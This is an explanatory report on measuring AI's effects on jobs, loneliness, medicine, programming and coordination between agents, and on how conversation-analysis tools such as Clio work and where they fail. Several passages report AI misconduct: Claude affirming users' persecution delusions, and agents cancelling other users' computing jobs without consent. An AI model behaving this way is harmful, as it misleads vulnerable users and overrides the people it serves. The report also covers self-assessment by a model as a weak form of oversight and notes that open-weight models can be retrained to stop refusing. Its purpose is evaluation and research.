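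| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and workplaces that encourage use | Non-users and other workplaces, same occupations | No effect above 2% on average |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 | Never-adopters of similar size, same industry | Employment 8% below trend |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | European firms, by predicted adoption | Firms with lower predicted adoption | No job losses, 4% higher productivity |

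Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind their peers, and the gap is still growing. AI is a plausible cause, but nobody has established how much of the gap it explains. So far, there is little sign of job losses across the whole economy. These conclusions could become outdated quickly, because the most detailed Danish records end before AI agents were in wide use. The Stanford team now updates its main results every month on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*.

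### What exposure doesn't show

According to Goodger and Wierzbicka, the four indicators that the Brussels workshop ranked highest, from junior vacancies to the labour share of GDP, differ greatly in how reliable their sources are and in how strongly anyone can attribute a change in them to AI. Changes in the labour share are probably the hardest to attribute, since energy prices, taxes and the growth of particular industries all affect it.

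The workshop's participants stressed that exposure to AI doesn't necessarily mean displacement. All 11 occupations in the Danish survey are highly exposed, yet most of the change was in what people did at work. Among chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools, about one in six had taken on entirely new tasks. For example, lawyers wrote rules for using AI, and marketing staff edited its drafts. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot still reported extra work because of AI, largely from monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of it, even though their occupation's high exposure might suggest they would have less to do.

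Chatbots also seem to help some people change occupation. Users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since 2022, particularly to IT support and office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard can't be sure whether chatbots made these moves possible or whether people who had just changed occupation found chatbots especially useful. A labour ministry that tracked only vacancies and job losses would miss these moves.

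### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely between surveys. The OECD's figure for 2025, cited above, was 20.2%. Bonin and colleagues put Denmark at 41%, the highest in the EU. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that around 70% of firms were actively using AI. A European Central Bank survey, described in Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026), found that 60% of firms with fewer than ten workers used AI, compared with almost 90% of those with at least 250.

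The countries and samples differ, but the meaning of "use" probably matters more. The central bank's researchers point out that a firm can use AI without investing in it, because online tools are easy to get. A bakery whose owner asks a free chatbot to write an advertisement might count as a user in one survey and not in another. Employers may also not know how much their workers use AI. At workplaces that did not encourage chatbots, provide them or offer any training, 41% of workers in the Danish survey had still used one for work.

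A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how much people use AI. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it regularly, but their average was only 1.5 hours a week. Over 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. In the Danish survey, among workers whose employers offered encouragement, tools and training together, 93% had tried a chatbot but only 28% used one daily. Officials who want to link adoption to jobs or productivity should therefore ask about hours or tasks. They could check the answers against AI companies' usage logs, but couldn't use the logs to check whether the work was any better.

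Firms that adopt AI also differ from those that don't. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that large Danish firms with good digital infrastructure were more likely to adopt AI, and that a workforce trained in science and engineering predicted adoption of its core technologies. If such firms then grow faster than others, they might have done so without AI.

### AI friends and loneliness

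In 2026 Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

As with isolation among heavy chatbot users, the survey can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. If lonely people are more likely to turn to AI, a product could reduce loneliness and a survey could still find more of it among users than non-users. Suppose that 20% of young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely but only a quarter of the others use AI as a friend. Then, before the chatbot has had any effect, a third of users are lonely (10 out of every 30), compared with a seventh of non-users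 (10 out of 70). If the chatbot then made a quarter of its lonely users no longer lonely, 25% of users would still be lonely, compared with 14% of non-users.

A trial can assign AI use at random, so that loneliness doesn't influence who uses it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. At first, voice seemed to leave people less lonely than text, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones.

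The most widely quoted result is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result doesn't show that heavier use caused either outcome. Lonely people may have talked more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so there was also no way to tell whether having one is better or worse than having none. To answer these questions, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to go without a chatbot, or at least randomly assign different daily limits.

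### A trial in breast cancer screening

Medicine has produced some of the clearest evidence of a benefit from AI. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The AI sorted scans by risk so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read the riskiest. In the full results, published in *The Lancet* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, without more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in the number of readings.

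Random assignment rules out the possibility that healthier women chose AI. The meaning of the benefit is less certain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These cancers matter because screening missed some of them.

The improvement came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, which the percentages don't show. For every 100 cancers in the ordinary group, screening found about 74 and the other 26 appeared later. The AI group had 12% fewer later cancers, or about 23, so screening must have found about 95 to have caught 80.5% of the total. AI support therefore led to about 21 more cancers found at screening but only three fewer found afterwards. Some of the extra cancers may be dangerous ones that doctors caught years early. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman,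 in which case treatment was unnecessary. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each kind.

For a health ministry, the trial is still strong evidence that AI can spare radiologists much of their reading without missing more cancers. It also measures what a minister wants to know more directly than most indicators of AI's effects do.

### Faster or slower programmers

The AI evaluator METR ran a trial in early 2025 on whether AI speeds up programming. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them 20% faster.

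The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies. The mistaken belief still matters because many surveys of AI's benefits ask people how much time they have saved. If experienced professionals can mistake a slowdown for a speedup, the large savings that Danish workers reported to Humlum and Vestergaard need checking against records of their output.

METR began a new trial in August 2025, but METR (2026) reported that many developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved*, the follow-up covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits,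 the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

A trial can miss a large benefit from AI if developers withhold the tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save two hours out of ten, or 20%, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR considers its new data unreliable for this reason. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. But METR called its data very weak evidence of how much faster they were.

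This will happen in other professions as people come to depend on AI. One alternative is to leave everyone free to use it and randomly choose who gets encouragement or training. Such a trial needs far more people, because encouragement or training changes only some people's use. In the Danish survey, daily use was 7% at workplaces with no initiative and 18% at those that only encouraged it. If a trial produced the same 11-point difference, the gap between the two groups' average outcomes would be about a ninth of the effect of daily use. Detecting it would take roughly 80 times as many participants as a trial in which everyone followed their assignment.

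### Doctors who lose practice

Neither kind of trial lasts long enough to show much about lost skills. The most direct evidence so far comes from an observational study of colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Afterwards the doctors used AI for only some patients. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

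Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result is more worrying because the doctors were experienced, and beginners would presumably have fewer habits to protect them.

However, patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so the later ones may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also carried out more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, compared with 795 in the first), so the doctors may have been more hurried. Three months is a short time for a doctor with years of experience to lose a skill, and the doctors may only have become less attentive when the software was off. The distinction hardly matters to a patient examined while the system is down, but it matters to a hospital because a reminder might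 restore attention, while only practice restores skill.

A better study would introduce AI at randomly chosen hospitals and regularly test how doctors at every hospital in the study perform without it. Testing before AI is introduced is essential because its apparent effect depends on the baseline. In the Polish centres, doctors who used AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was more than the 22.4% found without AI in the same months but less than the 28.4% found before anyone had AI.

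### Effects on markets and institutions

The colonoscopy figures show a general weakness of trials that randomise patients, customers or tasks. If the same doctors treat both groups, any change AI causes in the doctors affects both groups, so the comparison doesn't detect it. The trial correctly measures what AI adds for the next patient when doctors already work with it, but the hospital also needs to know how introducing the system affects everyone.

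The same problem occurs on a larger scale in markets. In a trial, an AI assistant may help some jobseekers at the expense of those without one. If every jobseeker has an assistant, that advantage disappears, and employers may receive twice as many polished application letters and stop reading them.

Researchers can capture some of these effects by assigning whole towns or hospitals instead of individuals. The cost is statistical, because people in the same town resemble one another. With *m* people in each town and a correlation *r* between their outcomes, a trial has to be larger by a factor of:

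1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With 20 towns of 1,000 jobseekers each and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, so the 20,000 jobseekers provide about as much information as 1,800 independent people. With so few towns, a factory closing in one of them could also distort the result. No trial can assign AI to half of a national labour market and isolate that half from the rest.

Some effects will also take longer to appear than any trial is likely to run. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from mentors. Young people have traditionally learned it in the junior jobs that are now harder to get. A trial that gave AI to randomly chosen law firms and followed them for two years might record a saving on junior salaries but would end long before the firms ran short of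 experienced lawyers.

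## Using AI to track AI's effects

Trials and national statistics take months or years to produce, and neither records what people and chatbots write to each other. AI companies have those records, but far too many for anyone to read. Some companies therefore use AI models to read them, and publish only totals and descriptions of groups. This shows quickly and in detail how people use AI. But the models make mistakes, and when a harm is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases.

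### How Clio works

The best-documented tool of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio* how it groups conversations. Suppose a tenant asks the chatbot Claude for help with a letter to her landlord about a damp bedroom. A model first answers a set question about the conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out anything private. Its answer might be "write a complaint to a landlord about damp". Ordinary software extracts simpler facts, such as the number of messages.

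Clio then groups similar answers. It converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then places *k* centre points among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses *k*, which can be many thousands. The tenant's request might be grouped with other complaints about housing.

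Next, a model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description. Clio discards any group with too few conversations. It also discards any group with too few accounts, because one person could ask for a hundred letters to the same landlord. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings. Analysts can browse the groups and their sizes but don't see the conversations.

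Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Someone who read one conversation a minute would need almost 1,700 hours.

Because the groups come from the conversations themselves, Clio can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. One large group consisted of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, sent from many accounts. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a coordinated operation, and the company removed the accounts.

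### Accuracy and privacy

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues gave it 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, on 20 known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about 18 worrying topics, such as making illegal drugs, it got 84% right. Claude both wrote and sorted these conversations, so they may have been tidier than real ones. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. The most common error was leaving out part of a long conversation that covered several subjects.

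These results apply only to topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the 2024 tests did not cover questions about a user's emotional state or the model's behaviour. These questions matter most for unintended consequences and are probably harder to answer. Readers who usually agree on whether a conversation is about tax may well disagree about whether the user has become too dependent on the chatbot.

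To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate 5,000 conversations. The model found information that could identify a person or a specific group in about 10% of them, in about 1.5% after the first summary, and in none of the final descriptions. In 2026 Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from published groups. They failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. New attacks may do better, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries.

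Anthropic plans to raise Clio's minimum group size substantially. This would protect people's privacy better, but it would also hide more of the small groups where a rare harm might first appear. When the company uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum sizes and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few staff have access. A government that asked for this enforcement version would be asking for surveillance.

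### What people use chatbots for

For its latest Economic Index report, published in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, whereas each earlier report covered a single week. Personal matters made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A rise was certain before the deadline, so the spike is a useful check that the method detects real changes.

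Anthropic also classified what each conversation produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). To study work, it matches each request to the occupation that typically performs the task, but it can't be sure who is asking, so it may classify a shopkeeper with a question about a lease as a lawyer.

The company linked some of this usage to a survey of about 9,700 users. Those who handed over whole tasks more often were more optimistic about their future pay and job prospects, and 57% of all respondents felt that AI had made their skills more valuable. However, only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The survey also left out infrequent users, so it would largely miss people who tried Claude and found it useless. Anthropic also points out that a person's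 skill can decline even while they report learning more.

ChatGPT's users seem to want different things. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and academic economists, used models to classify a sample of more than a million conversations from consumer accounts. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and only about 2% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. The study understates use at work because it excluded business accounts, and its data are now well over a year old. But a ministry that took either company's users as typical would clearly misjudge the balance between work and private use.

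The most frequent uses of AI aren't necessarily the most important. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. About a third of these sessions (33.7%) were spent analysing data, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, but scientists in a survey rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. If AI improved the few conversations in which scientists choose what to study, it could have a large effect on science while barely changing the usage figures.

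### Conversations that may distort judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their moral judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In one group of conversations, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude told them they were right. In another, users asked what to write to someone they were dating and apparently sent Claude's messages word for word.

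A cheap model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of harm occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

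These figures describe potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to do. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message and then writing "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to the average one, so a company that measured success by approval would have counted many of them as successes. The share of worrying conversations among those with user feedback also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started leaving feedback.

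They compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. This test is lenient, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening step also lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Suppose that a harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). In a million conversations it would produce these results:

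| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | **10,890** | **989,110** | **1,000,000** |

The classifier flags 1.09% of conversations, about 11 times the true rate of harmful ones, and only 8% of its flags are correct (900 of 10,890). It misclassifies a small share of conversations, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so false flags outnumber correct ones.

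If the analyst knows how often the classifier errs, they can work backwards. The flagged share consists of harmful conversations that the classifier catches and harmless ones that it fails to clear:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

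The formula is very sensitive to errors in the assumed specificity. Suppose the classifier clears 99.5% of harmless conversations, but the analyst still believes the figure is 99%. It now flags 900 harmful and 4,995 harmless conversations, or about 0.59% of the total. The formula then gives (0.0059 − 0.01)/0.89, or about −0.46%, which is impossible, so the analyst can see that something is wrong. If the classifier clears only 98.5%, the formula gives 0.66%, which looks plausible but is more than six times too high.

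People would have to check about 150,000 harmless conversations to measure specificity precisely enough (to within 0.05 percentage points, with 95% confidence).

The same difficulty affects the rates Sharma and colleagues report. Their 95% interval for distorted beliefs that users actually adopted is 0.045% to 0.052%, but it accounts only for sampling error. If their method wrongly flagged one conversation in 4,000, about half of the recorded cases would be false. They suggest their figures are probably a lower bound, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never return to tell it so, but that is true only if the missed cases outnumber the false alarms. The screening step should help, because it removes many harmless conversations before the stronger model can misclassify them. The contrast between relationships and software is more reliable than the rates themselves, because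 it is too large for a small, uniform error to explain.

### Correcting the count with human readers

People can correct a model's totals without reading everything. In prediction-powered inference, a fairly new statistical method, a model labels all the conversations and people label a random sample of them. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the estimate is:

estimate = model's average over all conversations + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

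Suppose a model classifies 30% of a million conversations as being about work. People read 1,000 of them and find that the model wrongly labelled 60 as work and 20 as not work. The average correction is (20 − 60)/1,000, or −4 percentage points, so the estimate is 26%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give a margin of 2.7 points, and people would have to read about 2,450 conversations to match the combined method. A worse model would widen the margin, but the estimate would still be right on average, provided the sample is random and the human labels are correct.

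The method is much less useful for rare harms. In the example where the harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations, the model mislabels 1% of all conversations, so the correction adds more noise than the model's labels remove. An analyst can give those labels less weight, but even the best weight would save only about 7% of the human reading.

It makes more sense to have people read mostly flagged conversations. If they read 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations and find 83 real cases, the classifier catches harm in about 0.09% of all conversations, with a margin of error of 0.02 percentage points. A regulator could rely on that as a minimum. The cases the classifier misses are much harder to count, because only about one in 10,000 of the cleared conversations is harmful.

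All this requires someone to read private conversations, which Clio is designed to avoid. A company could ask users for permission, but those who agree may have less to hide. It could also use public collections such as WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to a chatbot and published the conversations. But people use WildChat more casually than Claude. In 2026, outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, and some that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's conversations. A correction calculated from WildChat could go wrong in the same way.

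### Reading public documents

When a model works from public documents, anyone can check its work. Cen and colleagues used such documents to map ties between AI companies. They started with 36 developers and ran month-by-month Google searches for each, pairing the company's name with words such as "partnership" or "investment". Software downloaded the pages it could open. A language model then read each page twice, independently, and listed every pair of organisations with a tie, along with a one-sentence description and the supporting passage. It also classified each tie by type, direction and status (established, proposed or over).

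The team checked five fields by hand in each of 50 randomly chosen relationships: the article's title, the two names, the type of tie and its status. They verified all five fields in 45 relationships. They couldn't check four, for instance because the page no longer existed, and in one the model had labelled an established tie "proposed". One error in the 46 they could check is a good result, though with so few checks the true error rate could be as high as about 11%.

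The check shows how often a recorded tie is right, but not how many ties the model missed. To estimate that, people could read a random sample of the pages and list every tie they find. Capture-recapture estimates missing incidents from the overlap between two lists. Using it on the model's two readings would take less work, but the estimate would be too low because the same model will tend to overlook the same ties both times.

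A model can only extract information from pages that the search finds. The searches were in English and from San Francisco, and the software couldn't open many pages behind paywalls, so deals that only the Chinese press reported are likely to be missing. Cen and colleagues also dropped organisations with fewer than three entries, partly to remove names that the model had invented. This probably also removed some real but obscure suppliers, any of which could be the only one of its kind.

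### Models that judge themselves

In most of these studies of conversations, a company uses its own model to evaluate its own chatbot. The model may share the chatbot's faults and so fail to detect them. For example, if training has led Claude to treat agreeing with an upset person as kind, it may not flag a transcript in which Claude does so. For its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude assess how successful Claude had been at its tasks.

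METR relies on similar judgements in its work on how much time programmers save. It had Claude estimate how long people's tasks would have taken them without AI, and found that such estimates correlated with how long developers took in an earlier study. This suggests that Claude can rank tasks by length, but the correlation would be just as high if Claude exaggerated every estimate by the same factor. If a task takes an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it, the saving is 25%, but if Claude estimated two hours without AI, the saving would appear to be over 60%.

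The bias can also work against the company. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to find fault when someone asks it to describe harms, so it can label ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy" and help with a legal question as "uncredentialed legal advice". Clio's instructions add to this tendency by telling the model to prefer descriptions that state harm clearly.

A second model from another company can help by flagging disagreements for people to resolve. But different companies' models can make the same mistakes, as with the hiring software that rejects the same applicants, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers. Having people label a random sample corrects for the bias, whatever its source, as long as they don't share it.

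### Questions the method can't avoid

Even open-ended grouping depends on what someone asked the model about each conversation. If the question is "What did the assistant do wrong?" and the model can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault, however small, in every conversation, and a harmless product will look dangerous.

The groups are also unreliable for counting. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends using open-ended groups to discover what is happening and fixed categories to measure how often it happens. For example, if a first run finds people asking Claude whether to stop taking a medicine, analysts can define that category carefully, test it against human labels and count it every month. If the company still has older conversations,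 analysts can count it in those too, which gives them a baseline from before anyone knew about the problem, something few other indicators offer.

Transcripts don't show what happens outside the conversation. A pupil who asks for an essay may study it or hand it in unread, and a man who says he will confront his brother may decide not to. Sharma and colleagues could also examine only one conversation at a time, so they could miss patterns that take months to emerge. Nor do transcripts show what would have happened without Claude. Someone whom Claude encouraged in a delusion might have found the same encouragement on an internet forum.

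Surveys linked to usage, like Anthropic's, help with some of this. A company could also randomly vary how its chatbot responds, for instance by having it suggest a second opinion more often to some users. A few months later, it could ask everyone how things turned out. The company would need users' consent, and an outside body should probably approve the design.

### Who can see the data

Companies decide which questions to study, which customers to include and what to publish. Clio's first published results and the disempowerment study left out business accounts, where some of the effects on employment would appear first. Companies sometimes publish unwelcome findings, and most of what the public knows about disempowering conversations with Claude comes from researchers at Anthropic. But outsiders can't tell what a company has studied but not published, or replicate the studies it has published.

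In 2026 Anthropic let METR and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford run their own studies through Clio. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had published independent studies of an AI company's usage data. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, however, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford group's early results link users' feelings to Claude's behaviour. For example, people were more positive when Claude was warm, though cheerful users may also bring out warmer replies.

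The contracts limited Anthropic's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the groups in each study, mostly descriptions of how people had got round its safeguards, and published the rest. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. Anthropic may well have been right, but the Oxford researchers couldn't check because they never saw the conversations.

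Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs and had the final say over what to share. These arrangements are reasonable for a pilot, but as a permanent system they would let a company turn away the researchers most likely to find something wrong. Anthropic describes the process as slow and demanding, and hasn't yet decided how far to expand it.

Governments already have ways to collect the figures on AI use by industry, region and purpose that Stein and colleagues proposed. Britain's Digital Economy Act of 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to supply data, and payment companies already send the office aggregated figures. Such totals reveal little about any individual. Users could also donate their conversations without going through the AI company, but the sample would include only volunteers.

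Goodger and Wierzbicka want researchers to have a legal right of access, which would not depend on a company's goodwill. Conversations could still stay on the company's computers, as they did in the pilot, with researchers sending in questions and receiving totals. A public body would have to decide who qualifies and check that a question about a small town or a rare illness couldn't expose anyone.

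The companies' answers would also have to be comparable. If OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own model and their own definition of dependence, a difference between their rates may be due more to the classifiers than to the users. A statistics office could write one definition and have both companies apply it. It could also write several thousand conversations with known answers, keep them secret, and run them through each company's system to measure its sensitivity and specificity. Invented conversations are probably easier to classify than real ones, so people would still need to read some real ones, with the users' permission, before the office published a rate for anything rare.

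## Reading the indicators together

Suppose a benefits ministry uses one company's AI model in all its offices, then divides the work among five suppliers. Its decentralisation figures improve at once. An outage at one company also no longer stops every payment, but the ministry's auditors now have five models to understand and five sets of records to collect. An official who follows each indicator separately could miss that all these changes came from the same decision.

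### Many suppliers or few

More suppliers make a service more robust if one can stand in for another, but they also give an attacker more targets. Suppose ten suppliers each have an independent 10% chance of failing. If the failure is an outage, a hospital that can switch suppliers loses service only when all ten fail, which has a one in ten billion chance (0.1¹⁰). But a criminal looking for a weak safeguard needs only one supplier to fail, and the chance of that is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice, suppliers' failures are correlated, so the hospital is less safe than this calculation suggests.

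Having several suppliers also limits the power of each. A government that relies on one company can't credibly threaten to suspend it, because that would stop the government's own services. With a second supplier, the government can make that threat and compare the two companies' prices and safety claims. This works only if the suppliers are independent of each other, and they may all still depend on the same few chipmakers.

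The case against spreading control is strongest for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can add a filter, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't take it back. But the same freedom lets a hospital adapt a model to its patients, keep their records on its own computers, and continue using the model if a foreign supplier cuts off access.

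Many developers are also harder to oversee than a few. A regulator with enough staff for ten thorough audits a year can examine every model from five developers that each release two models a year. With fifty such developers, it can examine only a tenth of the models. The regulator can concentrate on the most capable ones, as the European Union does by placing extra duties on models with systemic risk. This makes sense if danger increases with capability, but it could miss a less capable model that millions of teenagers use as a companion.

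Much of this disagreement comes from different fears. People who want AI widely distributed tend to worry about what a few powerful companies or governments will do with it, while their opponents worry more about criminals and terrorists. A concentration figure doesn't show which danger is greater, so a lower HHI isn't always better. For most public services, the case for several suppliers seems stronger, because outages and dependence on one vendor are common risks and the software can do little damage if misused. The case is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because an attacker needs only one unguarded copy.

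### One agent for everyone or one each

Control can also be spread among users by giving each person their own AI agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when such agents have to share something scarce. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models in each. In every scenario, they compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users, with a team of agents that each served one user and could message each other.

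The settings were a shared computing budget for researchers, a queue of software changes waiting for release, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, and group orders or bookings for food and travel. The researchers made each request easy for one agent to handle, so that any failure would be due to poor coordination. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as percentages of the best possible outcome.

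| Setting | Coordinator (Opus / Sonnet) | Team of separate agents (Opus / Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| Software release queue | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Clinic, patient explains everything in one call | 83 / 89 | 71 / 85 |
| Clinic, facts arrive over several calls | 85 / 60 | 70 / 45 |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that couldn't exchange messages did far worse with the computing budget, at 7% for Opus and 2% for Sonnet. But in the clinic, Opus's agents did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

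The failures differed by setting. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the message.

Some of the remedies were simple. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator didn't have those instructions, so this doesn't show that a team does better than a coordinator when both have them. For the group orders, the researchers blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, and reran the episodes in which Opus had failed. Opus then honoured the request in 73% of them, but rerunning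 the same episodes with no change fixed 46%, so the block accounts for only part of the improvement.

These results are weaker evidence against decentralisation than they may seem. Each team ran on a single model, so the experiment varied the number of agents but not the number of suppliers. The scenarios also made users compete for something scarce, which many real requests don't. Who owns the coordinator also matters. A clinic can reasonably run one for its own calendar, but if one company's agent divided resources among competing businesses, those businesses would want to know whose interests it served.

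The group score also left out how agents treated each other. With the computing budget, agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, so a manager who looked only at total output would have favoured the agents that overrode other people's wishes.

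Agents that share a model can also fail together by making the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 agents running on a GPT model a tip about which road to take. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. The average for the whole group was therefore 71 minutes, which looks like an improvement but doesn't show that the agents' journeys were much longer than the people's.

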